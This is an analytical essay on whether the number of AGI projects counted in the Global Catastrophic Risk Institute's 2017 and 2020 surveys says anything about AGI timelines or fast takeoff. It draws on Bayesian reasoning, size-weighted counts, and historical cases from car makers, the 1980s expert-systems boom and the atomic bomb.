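# The number of AGI projects as an indicator of AGI timelines and of the risk of rapid development

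## What an AGI project is and what a count of them might show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Many organisations say they want to build it, and since 2017 researchers have tried to count them. The count is appealing as a warning sign because growth in the number of projects might mean that AGI will come sooner, more suddenly, or with more danger.

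The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has published two counts of AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72. The provisional answer, to be tested against the cases, is that the number of projects is weak evidence about the date of AGI, and that its meaning depends heavily on how one defines a project and what question one wants to answer with it.

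### AGI and AGI projects

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines AGI in nearly the words used above. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Rival definitions have since multiplied, and they set different targets. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, according to Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities.

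The choice of definition can determine whether AGI is still in the future. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle benchmark on which Astra had just done extremely well, said that saturating the benchmark does not prove AGI. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the research firm Forrester classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI, while the AGI Society, a body of researchers in the field, held that the published evidence does not yet support the claim.

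Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family could not be assessed because the necessary evidence about the replacement of labour was missing. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight. Still, it seems right that the answer depends on the definition, and this affects counts of projects too. A company whose leaders think they have already built AGI could stay on a list of groups "working towards" it or be dropped, depending on the preferences of whoever keeps the list.

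An AGI project is an organisation or team that works to build AGI, as defined by whoever is counting. Fitzgerald and colleagues include a group if it describes its work as AGI, or if its research aims at something that people regard as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence (AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence). By AGI they mean AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and they say that such a system need not be very advanced. A project can therefore be on their list while aiming at something well short of the human-level AI whose arrival date forecasters debate.

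Their treatment of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's chatbots, matters even more. They leave out groups that do only deep learning, unless a group says that it is trying to build AGI. There was too much deep-learning work to survey project by project, and including it would have swamped everything else. As a result, if two laboratories ran identical deep-learning experiments and only one said it was trying to build AGI, only that one would be counted.

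### Arriving soon and changing suddenly

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will first exist. A useful timeline is a probability distribution (10% by one year, 50% by some later year), and its dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the similar-sounding milestone of full automation of labour.

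People who ask whether a growing field means "rapid development" may be asking whether AGI will arrive soon, or whether change will be sudden once AGI is near. The second possibility is known in the literature as a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable within months or less. The cut-off at months is a convention, and writers draw it in different places.

Everitt and colleagues discuss when AGI might arrive separately from what might follow, because the arguments about each have little in common. To assess the date, they look at surveys of researchers and at trends in algorithms and computing costs. The argument for sudden progress after AGI arrives rests on recursive self-improvement, in which an AGI improves its own design and the improved version finds further improvements. If this process speeds up, the result is an "intelligence explosion". They summarise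 Toby Walsh's objections that self-improvement may run into diminishing returns, and that growth which looks explosive on one scale of intelligence may look ordinary on another. They do not find these objections conclusive, but they report little consensus on either the date or what follows it.

Rapid development can mean that AGI arrives soon or that it improves quickly once it arrives, and either can happen without the other. AGI could arrive in 2029 and then improve slowly for twenty years, or arrive in 2070 and far surpass people within a week. A larger number of projects might bring the date forward while making it less likely that one team gets far ahead, since its rivals would be close behind. Whether more teams mean more danger is a separate question, which theorists have studied with models of races.

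### Three links between the count and the date

Suppose that the number of projects doubles in three years. At least three explanations fit, and they have very different consequences for a timeline.

New projects may bring AGI sooner. More groups can try more ideas and train more people, so one of them may find a missing piece earlier than a smaller field would have. If so, the number of projects is a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the thing it signals, as the number of building permits changes before the number of finished houses.

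Or visible progress may attract the projects. A system does something striking, investors and engineers conclude that AGI is feasible after all, and they found companies. The count is then a lagging indicator of progress, much as unemployment often keeps rising for a while after a recession ends. Fitzgerald and colleagues consider an explanation like this for the growth in corporate projects between 2017 and 2020, suggesting that long-term research on AGI may have begun to deliver short-term profits. A count that lags progress can still rise before AGI arrives, because the striking demonstrations come first. It would then be a real sign that AGI is coming, but anyone who had watched the demonstrations would learn nothing new from it.

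The remaining possibility is that publicity or cheap money raises the count without any further progress toward AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues write that the new corporate projects could simply reflect the much more general growth of interest in AI. Outside their main total, they also found 39 projects that professed a focus on AGI but showed little or no research on it, and they suspect that some of these were using the term to attract attention. Aguilera Briones argues more broadly that the term spread as a marketing and fundraising label faster than anyone gave it testable content.

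A count of projects by keyword can rise simply because labels change. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that has US federal agencies write "superintelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Infobae pointed out that the definition stayed the same for the time being. A keyword count of federal superintelligence programmes would therefore rise sharply without any system becoming more capable.

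All of these processes probably operate at once. Progress attracts money, which funds some research that produces more progress and some projects that do little research. A correlation between the number of projects and the state of the art can't separate these processes on its own, but timing and evidence of what the new projects did can help. The count may not even rise as AGI approaches. If the last steps need computers that only a handful of firms can afford, the number of serious projects could fall as AGI gets close.

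### How far a count should move a forecast

News about the number of projects should change a forecast only so far as the news is more probable in a world where AGI is near than in one where it is far off. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number: the probability of the evidence if AGI is near, divided by its probability if AGI is far. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form:

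odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

As an example with invented figures, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% probability of arriving within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The number of projects then doubles. Suppose such a doubling has a probability of 60% if AGI will arrive within ten years and 50% if it won't, since technological fashion can also increase the number of projects. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.30. The new probability is 0.30 / 1.30, or about 23%, an increase of about three percentage points.

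Most of the weakness comes from the assumed 50% probability of a doubling if AGI is far off. If that probability were only 10%, the likelihood ratio would be 6 and the same doubling would raise the forecast from 20% to 60%. So anyone who treats a rising count as an alarm has to argue that such growth would be rare without real progress towards AGI. Publicity undermines that argument because it could make a doubling fairly likely whether AGI is near or not.

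Five doublings in the number of projects, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the forecaster's probability from 20% to about 38%, but only if the doublings were independent of one another given the true date. A single investment boom could produce all five, in which case the probability should rise by less.

How much a doubling in the number of projects should change a forecast also depends on what the forecaster already knows. Someone who has seen the latest test results should compare how probable the doubling is, given those results, if AGI is near and if it is far. If founders respond only to the same public results, the two probabilities are equal, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change.

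### Four tests for a count

Four questions help to judge how good any actual count of projects is, and they apply to earlier technologies as well as to AI.

Two careful researchers who count AGI projects by the same rules should reach roughly the same total, and the rules should stay fixed from year to year. This consistency is hard to achieve. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that other researchers may interpret the same material differently, and their own wider search later raised the total for 2017 from 45 to 70.

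The number of active AGI projects may not change before progress does, because of how projects are counted. Fitzgerald and colleagues treat a project as active if it issued some visible update during a three-year window. The update need not show any progress, since the work may go on in private. A project that disbanded in 2019 therefore still counts for 2020. Even if founders and investors had excellent foresight about when to quit, their exits would appear late in the published count.

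A count of AGI projects might be of some use as an indirect sign of progress, because the direct measures have faults. The obvious direct measures are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model) and benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that no clear framework exists for measuring progress towards AGI, and Live Science reported that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the ARC Prize benchmark depending on the software around the model. Even so, a direct measure can provide information that a list of organisations does not. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, from 2023, a score of 27% on their scale and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 57%. Both models are old now, but the results show how far the total had risen and also what GPT-5 lacked, such as the long-term storage of new memories, on which it scored zero.

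A plain count of AGI projects gives a hobbyist's project the same weight as a major laboratory's. Of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, 30 were small, with about five full-time staff or fewer, and four were large, with about fifty or more. The largest had over 100 times the personnel of the smallest. Some weighting by size is better than none, but size is only a rough measure of the ability to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues caution that it may mislead, because talent, funding, computing power and the choice of technical approach also matter.

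One way to account for differences in size is to calculate the effective number of projects, which is the number of equal-sized projects that would give the same concentration of resources as the real ones. The usual method is to square each project's share of the total resources, add up the squares and divide 1 by the sum. For example, a field with four projects of 100 people each and 30 projects of one person each has 34 projects but an effective number of about 4.6. If 34 more people each start a project alone, the plain count doubles to 68, while the total workforce grows by 8% and the effective number rises to about 5.4.

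## The surveys that counted 45, 70 and 72 projects

In surveys for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum counted 45 AGI projects in 2017, and Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 in 2020. Nearly all of this 60% increase came from the wider search used in 2020. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied that search to 2017 as well, they found that at least 70 projects had been active then.

### How the institute found and sorted projects

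Baum finished the first survey, which runs to 99 pages, in November 2017. He worked through 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the AGI conferences and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar, drew on what he already knew, and followed leads from his reading. Most of these sources favour people who publish research papers, so he could easily have missed a start-up with a website and no publications.

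For the 2020 edition, Fitzgerald and colleagues updated the review of journal and conference papers and added two sources: Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers host code. They also took suggestions from readers of the first survey. They did most of the work between June and September 2020 and searched only in English.

The surveys counted a project as active if it had any visible update within three years, so the 2017 total covers 2015 to 2017 and the 2020 total covers 2018 to 2020. This rule also let the authors recount 2017 later. If a website launched in 2018 described work that began in 2016, they counted the project in both periods, using the Internet Archive to establish when the site first appeared.

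The inclusion rule produced a very mixed list. It includes ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University, a theory of human thought with software for simulating it. It also includes the Human Brain Project, a European research consortium, because the authors treat a computer emulation of a brain as a kind of AGI. Nigel, a personal assistant from a company called Kimera, is listed as well, although Kimera announced in 2016 that Nigel was already the first AGI technology ready for commercial use. The authors left out makers of specialised chips and organisations that work only on safety, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because neither group is trying to build an AGI.

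They sorted the projects into five sizes by approximate full-time staff:

- small: 5 or fewer
- small-medium: 5 to 15
- medium: 15 to 30
- medium-large: 30 to 50
- large: 50 or more

The authors judged a project's size by its funding, publications, part-time staff and outside collaborators as well as its staff numbers. For a company with other business, they tried to judge only the AGI part. Where a project did not list its staff, they looked for them on LinkedIn. Baum had used no fixed bands in 2017, and ten of the size labels that differ between the two surveys differ only because the method changed.

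### Where the 27 extra projects came from

Of the 72 projects active in 2020, 33 had appeared in Baum's survey and 39 had not. But 24 of those 39 had already been active by 2017, and he had simply missed them. Only 15 had started since. Meanwhile 12 of his 45 projects had gone quiet, as had one more that the later search turned up, a small project called BasicAI. The sums are:

projects active in 2017 = 45 + 24 + 1 = 70

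projects active in 2020 = 70 − 13 + 15 = 72

So of the 27 projects that separate 45 from 72, better searching accounts for 25 and change in the field accounts for two.

How Fitzgerald and colleagues found the 39 newcomers provides a second check. They found 14 through Crunchbase, 11 through GitHub and one through a reader of the first survey. The 2017 methods would have found the other 13, so repeating the old search in 2020 would have produced 33 + 13 = 46 projects, compared with 45 in 2017. The count barely changes between the two years, whether one applies the old method to both or the new one.

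The wider search also found more private projects than academic ones, reversing the balance in Baum's survey. When the authors re-sorted Baum's 45 projects by their own rules, 20 were at least partly academic and 11 were at least partly in private companies. Their recount for the same year has 21 academic projects and 32 private ones. Baum had found nearly all the academic projects but only about a third of the private ones, as would be expected from a search of journals and conference proceedings.

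Even 70 is probably too low for 2017. The 2020 survey could not search Crunchbase and GitHub as they stood in 2017, though it argues that this matters little because profiles tend to stay online after a project ends. The survival rates cast doubt on that argument. Of the 45 projects that Baum found while they were running, 12 (27%) had stopped by 2020, compared with just one (4%) of the 25 found only in hindsight. The likelier explanation seems to be that start-ups that have closed are hard to find three years later, though obscure start-ups may also last much longer than university laboratories. If the projects found late had really stopped at the same rate as Baum's, there would have been about 33 of them, making the 2017 total about 78, an estimate that does not appear in the survey. On those figures, the number of visible projects fell slightly, to 72, by 2020.

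Although the total barely changed between the two periods, the number of at least partly academic projects fell from 21 to 15, while the number in private companies rose from 32 to 39. The academic decline came mostly from project leaders moving to other work or retiring. Among the companies on the 2017 list, Microsoft bought and dissolved Maluuba, and Real AI went quiet. Real AI was a small Hong Kong firm whose technical research rested on the premise that deep learning could scale up to AGI. Its disappearance shows that a project can end without its idea failing.

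At least one early reader, Yamakawa (2021), interpreted the totals correctly. In *The whole brain architecture approach*, he cited the figure of 72 and added that the number had changed little since 2017, although 15 new projects, mostly private, had joined. He had an interest in the count because the initiative he was writing for is one of the 72.

### What the total of 72 misses and blurs

Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence at the time. One was Olbrain, an Indian robotics company founded in 2017, which launched its website in 2018. Some of the six may have been in "stealth mode", keeping quiet while they developed a product, and others may just have been slow to put up a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that about six projects may similarly have had no public presence in 2020.

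This makes the comparison between the years slightly unfair, because the recount for 2017 includes that year's hidden projects, while the total for 2020 can't include its own. Adding six to the 2020 total of 72 gives 78, the same as the estimate above for 2017 after allowing for dead projects that left no trace. Both corrections are rough, and the exact match is a coincidence. They have opposite effects on the apparent growth between the two years, and neither gives much reason to think that the field was growing quickly.

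Hidden projects are a bigger problem for forecasting than their number suggests, because the newest projects should be the most useful for early warning but are also the most likely to be missed. The survey also raises the possibility of secret military projects. It found nine projects with military connections, mostly funding for basic research, and no sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though such a programme would presumably be kept secret.

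Another 39 projects, distinct from the 39 newcomers, claimed an interest in AGI without visibly working on it. Their descriptions show why the authors left them out of the total. On GitHub, a program that plays draughts and a code library for handling dates and times both carried an AGI tag. On Crunchbase, three companies offered medical treatments, investment software and "high-performance" computing in very similar language about cognitive computing and AGI, and none had a working website. Including all 39 would have raised the total from 72 to 111. The line between research and labelling is not sharp. The authors acknowledge that some of the 39 may have been doing real work out of sight, and one artificial-life simulator appears both among them and in a separate appendix of notable projects that did not qualify.

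Some entries on the main list are based largely on what the projects say about themselves. ORBAI, a small American company that started in 2018, said it intended to reach true AGI by 2025, and it counts as one project in the total, just as DeepMind does.

It's also unclear how many separate attempts the 72 projects represent. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET. Henry Markram initiated both the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, a Swiss brain-simulation project that shares its research strategy. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was the parent of two projects, and Microsoft had its own research group on the list and also backed OpenAI. Counting each of these pairs as one project would reduce the total to 68, a larger change than the total underwent in three years.

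### Weighting the projects by size

The effective number of projects deals with part of this problem, because one-person projects hardly affect it. It can be calculated directly from sizes:

effective number = (sum of sizes)² / (sum of squared sizes)

This gives the same answer as the calculation from shares. If one project dwarfs all the others, the effective number falls towards 1.

Neither survey calculates an effective number, and the bands have to stand in for exact headcounts. Suppose that a small project has 3 people, a small-medium one 10, a medium one 22, a medium-large one 40 and a large one 150. The first four figures are reasonable midpoints. The last is closer to a guess, because the top band has no upper limit and Fitzgerald and colleagues say only that the largest teams had over 100 full-time staff. For 2020 the sum of sizes is then

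(30 × 3) + (23 × 10) + (13 × 22) + (2 × 40) + (4 × 150) = 1,286

and the sum of squared sizes is

(30 × 9) + (23 × 100) + (13 × 484) + (2 × 1,600) + (4 × 22,500) = 102,062.

Squaring 1,286 and dividing by 102,062 gives about 16.2. The 2017 projects were sorted into the same bands, so the same calculation works for them.

| | Baum's 2017 list | 2017 recount | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13 | 28 | 30 |
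| Small-medium | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Plain count | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Effective number, with assumed sizes | 13.0 | 16.5 | 16.2 |

Between Baum's list and the 2020 list, the plain count rises by 60% and the effective number by about 25%. Weighting by size reduces the false growth because the wider search found mostly small projects. Of the 39 newcomers, 25 were small, 12 small-medium, two medium and none large. Between the two columns that use the same search, the plain count rises by 3% and the effective number falls by about 2%, since the field lost a couple of medium-sized projects and gained a few smaller ones. Both changes are too small to mean anything, given how rough the assumed sizes are.

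The level of the effective number is much less secure than its change over time. Almost everything depends on the size assumed for the four large projects:

| Assumed staff of each large project | 50 | 100 | 150 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number in 2020 | 35.6 | 22.7 | 16.2 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

By contrast, assuming that small projects have one person instead of three only lowers the result from 16.2 to 14.8. Finding out the true sizes of four organisations would therefore improve the estimate more than finding out those of the other 68. Those four may also differ in size. If one had 1,000 people and the other three had 150 each, the effective number would be about 4.2.

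The effective number of projects can rise when large projects are removed. Two of the four large projects, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, were brain simulations and could reasonably be left off the list. Removing both cuts the assumed workforce by 23% but raises the effective number from 16.2 to about 17.0, because the remaining workforce is more evenly spread. An increase could therefore mean that new projects have appeared or that a very large one has left the field. The effective number describes how concentrated the work is, so one also needs the total workforce to know how much work there is.

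### The count during the GPT years

The two surveys span an important period in the history of AI. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. OpenAI used that design in its first GPT model, released in June 2018, followed by GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. The number of parameters, the values a network learns in training, grew from 117 million in the first GPT model to 175 billion in GPT-3. All three models came out in the 2018 to 2020 window, during which the count of projects went from 70 to 72.

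Someone tracking only the number of projects would have seen no sign of this progress. It was visible at the time, since Yamakawa singled out OpenAI for its remarkable language-model results in the same short discussion in which he noted how little the count had changed. This case shows that a large advance can happen without a rise in the count, but one case with two data points can't show that such counts never rise ahead of progress.

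A defender of the indicator could argue that the number of projects rose well before the first GPT model. According to Yamakawa, many projects, including OpenAI, started around 2015, so a survey that began in 2012 might have shown the rise. There is no earlier total from the institute to test this. But Yamakawa also says that deep learning had begun to make steady progress by then. If the founders were responding to that, the new projects were at least partly a lagging sign of progress that others could already see.

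A more serious reply is that the surveys counted the wrong groups. Much of the work on the transformer came from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered Google Brain and noted that it had done some AGI research with DeepMind, but left it out because they judged that it focused on narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. They also looked carefully for AGI projects at seven large companies, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, and found none.

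The surveys left out most deep learning for good practical reasons, and they acknowledge that the landscape would look substantially different if AGI could come from these techniques. They also describe an "explosion" of deep-learning work in those years, so a broader rule would presumably have produced a steeply rising count while theirs stayed flat. The choice of rule would therefore have determined whether the indicator gave a warning. The steeper count would not obviously have been better, because it would have risen with every company that trained a network to sort photographs, whether or not AGI was any closer.

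By 2026 the most consequential projects on the 2020 survey's list were OpenAI, which had made GPT-6 Astra, and DeepMind. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which the survey had excluded. Baidu, Tencent, Microsoft and Facebook were on the list through their research groups, and all four companies went on to release large language models. Alibaba did too, although the survey had found no AGI project there.

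OpenAI and DeepMind were both in the large band in 2020, so narrowing the list to its four largest projects would have kept them, a respectable result for such a crude measure. But the other two were the brain simulations, and their size gave no sign that they were less likely to lead. The list also could not include Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Anthropic's origin suggests that large projects matter partly because new projects split off from them, and a count can include those new projects only once they exist.

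### Other ways of counting, and what the authors wanted

Other researchers have surveyed AGI work using units other than projects. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used public sources to identify who in China was taking steps towards general AI. It rejected "AGI" as an ambiguous term, which avoids some of the problems with self-applied labels, and proposed a standing "watchboard" with lists of indicators and keywords. Regular monitoring could at least show when a change happened, whereas two surveys three years apart show only the difference between them. Kumpulainen and Terziyan, of the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, mapped AGI-related papers published over five years. Papers have dates and are easy to count, but this approach would favour academic work even more than Baum's did, and it would miss companies that do not publish their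 results.

The project count failed as an alarm, but that is not really a failure of the surveys, which were not designed to predict a date. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute announced the first one as useful for risk management and policy. Fitzgerald and colleagues wanted to know the number of projects mainly because it might affect cooperation. They cite a race model in which additional teams increase the danger, and research on collective action in which the effect of numbers can go either way. Small groups often cooperate better when members can watch one another and free-riding is the main problem, while larger groups can do better when a task requires a lot of pooled resources.

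For that purpose it makes sense to search widely and include small projects, since a policy-maker may need to know about everyone who would have to follow a rule. It also makes sense to record details that would be of little use in a forecast. Thirty-two of the 72 projects had their lead institution in the United States and five in China, and the US was involved in six of the nine projects with a Chinese lead or partner. The authors took this as a sign of cooperation more than rivalry. They were less encouraged by the projects' attention to safety. Only 18 had dedicated safety work, 12 acknowledged the issue without working on it, four dismissed it, and the authors could not establish a position for the other 38. Thirty-three projects published at least some of their code, which makes any policy harder to enforce because people anywhere can build on it.

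The information about motives is weaker because it comes from public statements. Forty-five projects were at least partly in for-profit companies, but only three projects in the whole survey gave profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues presume many more sought it, and they worry that companies, whose share of projects is growing, could put profit ahead of safety.

Fitzgerald and colleagues say that assessing progress was beyond the scope of their work. They suspect that a few large projects may drive much of it, but they allow that the first AGI could come from a small, underfunded group that gets lucky. That group might be among the 30 small projects on their list, or it might not be listed because it doesn't have a website yet.

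## How the number of developers moved in earlier technologies

Economists have counted the producers of new products for decades, and their data are far better than the data on AGI projects. In most of the industries they studied, the number of producers rose, peaked and then fell steeply while the technology kept improving.

### Cars, tyres and televisions

Gort and Klepper's standard 1982 study tracked the number of producers of 46 products, including zippers, penicillin and computers, from each product's first commercial sale. It divided a market's history into five stages. *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms* (Agarwal and Gort, 1996) describes them as follows. In the first stage, a few firms have the market to themselves, and in the second, many others enter. The number of firms may level off for a while in the third stage, though many products skip it. In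 the fourth stage, the shakeout, more firms leave than enter. In the fifth, the number settles down without a consistent trend.

*Evolutionary trends of industry variables* (Agarwal, 1998) rebuilt the data for 33 products, nearly all from the same pool, and extended them to 1991. The number of firms rose and then fell for 25 of the 33 products. The timing of the peak varied widely. It came five years after introduction for electric shavers and 53 years after introduction for outboard motors.

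Klepper (2006), in *The Evolution of Geographic Structure in New Industries*, gives figures for three American industries:

| | Producers at the peak | Producers later |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 (1909) | 9 (1941) |
| Tyres | 278 (1922) | 51 (1940), 24 (1970) |
| Televisions | 105 (1949) | about 30 (late 1960s), 3 (1989) |

The number of car makers peaked the year after Ford introduced the Model T. Over the next 15 years, output grew by more than 20% a year on average, while the number of firms fell steadily. From about 1910 on, judging the technology by the number of firms would have led to the false conclusion that the car was in trouble. Personal computers followed a similar pattern. Open University's *Live fast, die young* reports that the number of firms peaked at 286 in 1987. As with cars, the peak came within 10 to 15 years of the industry's infancy.

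Klepper counts only television manufacturers based in the United States, which were losing their market to Japanese companies from the late 1960s. The fall from 30 to 3 is therefore weak evidence of how the number of manufacturers changed worldwide.

The number of firms rises and then falls, so a very young industry can have about as many firms as a much older one. Agarwal and Gort show this with averages for 25 products, expressing the number of firms in each stage as a fraction of the product's long-run average. That fraction is 0.95 early in the wave of entry and 0.91 late in the shakeout. For a product with a long-run average of 40 firms, that is 38 firms and then about 36. The two points are roughly 30 years apart, based on the average lengths of the stages between them.

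Counting arrivals and departures separately removes much of the ambiguity. During the wave of entry, arrivals each year equal 21% of the existing number of firms and departures equal 5%. During the shakeout, arrivals equal 5% and departures 11%. These rates do not always show which stage an industry is in. The number of AGI projects was nearly flat from 2017 to 2020, with arrivals of about 7% a year and departures of about 6%, which would fit either a plateau before a shakeout or a mature industry.

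It also helps to know who the new firms are. Klepper's *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, a set of lecture slides, splits entrants by date. Of the 105 firms that entered the American tyre industry between 1901 and 1911, 11 became leading producers. Of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925, only five did. In televisions, seven of the 72 early entrants became leaders, compared with one of the 84 later entrants. Most of the growth in the number of firms thus came from companies that never became leading producers. Whether a firm already made radios was a better clue than the number of firms, and this was known before the television industry started. Of the industry's 14 top producers, 13 had already been making radios.

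Economists disagree about why firms leave an industry, so a falling count can mean different things. Klepper argues that early entrants grow large and can spread the cost of research over more output, until newcomers cannot catch up. Jovanovic and MacDonald, in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), trace the tyre shakeout to a single invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916, which raised the efficient size of a tyre factory. In both accounts, technical progress causes the shakeout. But Jovanovic and Tse, in *Creative Destruction in Industries* (2006), list other possible causes, such as a temporary drop in demand, mergers after deregulation, or many entrants discovering that they lack the necessary ability. A shakeout with one of these causes would be poor evidence of technical progress.

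Jovanovic and Tse also find that shakeouts tend to start sooner where prices fall faster, which they take as a measure of technical progress. The price of penicillin fell by 57% a year and its shakeout began after seven years, while the price of zippers fell by 4% a year and their shakeout began after 63. The comparison rests on only eight products, and some of the dates are disputable. For television, for example, Gort and Klepper counted from 1929, but later data put its commercial introduction in 1947.

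Agarwal's patent data are a separate reason not to assume that a field is stagnating when its number of firms falls. In 11 of the 20 technical products she examined, patenting peaked during such a decline.

A serious problem with applying these findings to AGI is that they cover only products that already existed. Gort and Klepper began counting when someone first sold a product, so their sample excludes products that nobody managed to build. AGI, on most definitions, does not exist yet. A closer comparison would be the number of inventors trying to build a car before anyone could buy one, which these data don't include. The shakeout pattern may be a reasonable guide to what will happen to companies that sell language models, but it is much weaker evidence about when one of them will build AGI.

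### The expert-systems boom of the 1980s

The AI boom of the 1980s is closer to AGI development in this respect, since some of its sponsors were aiming at machine intelligence that nobody had yet built. Its main commercial product was the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and applies them to a task such as diagnosing a fault.

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to develop a new kind of computer using logic programming and massively parallel processing. The United States followed in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, computer designs and AI software. Britain's Alvey Programme ran from 1984 to 1990 and supported work that included expert systems. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes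 the American initiative as pursuing what people would now call AGI.

The American and British programmes were reactions to the Japanese one. The three national programmes in three years were therefore closer to one piece of evidence that machine intelligence was within reach than to three independent pieces.

The number of companies also grew. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc., Texas Instruments and Xerox sold computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language then common in AI research. Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and others sold software for building expert systems. Histories of the period usually put the total number of AI companies in the hundreds, but unlike Klepper's yearly figures, this rough total doesn't show when companies entered and left. Some companies also shared a technical approach. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. came out of the same project at the Massachusetts Institute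 of Technology, and became separate companies because two of the people involved disagreed about financing.

The expert-systems industry was also small relative to the attention it received. *AI memories*, a recollection by someone who worked with AI vendors at the time, says that the business never became very large and that the vendors did not prosper much.

The AI boom of the 1980s then collapsed. According to *AI winter*, the market for Lisp machines failed in 1987, the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, and by 1993 customers were resisting deploying and maintaining new expert systems. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987. The Fifth Generation project contributed to research on logic programming but failed commercially. Expert systems did useful work on some narrow tasks, but the programmes did not produce the broad machine intelligence they had aimed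 to reach within ten years.

The chronology lists an "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, from 1974 to 1980, before the boom. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* argues that this first winter never happened and that the research community grew steadily during the 1970s. Funding can fall while the number of researchers grows, so indicators based on money and on people may move in opposite directions.

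The surge of projects in the 1980s involved serious researchers, companies and three governments, and it came when AGI was still at least four decades away. One episode can't establish how likely such an early surge is, but it makes the probability hard to treat as negligible.

### The atomic bomb

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms split when struck by neutrons. Over the next three years, scientists in Germany, France, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan researched nuclear energy or weapons with some government backing. An observer in 1940 could reasonably have counted about six national efforts, most of them small.

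The number of developers then fell, mainly because of the war. Germany's invasion of France in 1940 ended the French work, and two of the leading scientists took their research to Britain. Soviet work largely stopped after Germany invaded in 1941. In 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and their programme stayed small. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain pooled its work with the Manhattan Project, which the US Army had set up the year before. The project employed more than 100,000 people at its height and tested the first bomb in July 1945.

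A plain count gives four atomic bomb projects in 1944: the Manhattan Project, the German and Japanese projects, which were still going, and the Soviet project, which had restarted. Only the Manhattan Project was running factories to produce material for bombs. If it had 100,000 people and each of the other three had 1,000, which is a generous estimate for them, the effective number of projects would be about 1.06.

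Publications on fission declined too, because physicists deliberately withheld their results. The physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues in early 1939 not to publish their fission results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, but during 1940 American physicists organised a system for withholding sensitive papers. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, searched foreign journals for responses to his work. He found that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb in secret, and wrote to Stalin about it that April. Soviet spies had already sent home reports of the British work, so the letter was probably not decisive in restarting the Soviet programme.

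He could draw the inference because he knew who the leading researchers were and how much they had been publishing. A survey that counted visible work would have shown the field declining just as the effort was expanding. A search like Baum's, which relied heavily on published papers, would have had this problem.

A lack of public information is not a reliable sign of a large project either. Secrecy during the Second World War hid a huge atomic bomb project in the United States and a small one in Germany. Allied scientists knew that Germany had excellent physicists and an early start, and they feared for years that it was ahead. Allied investigators established only late in the war that the German programme was nowhere near a bomb.

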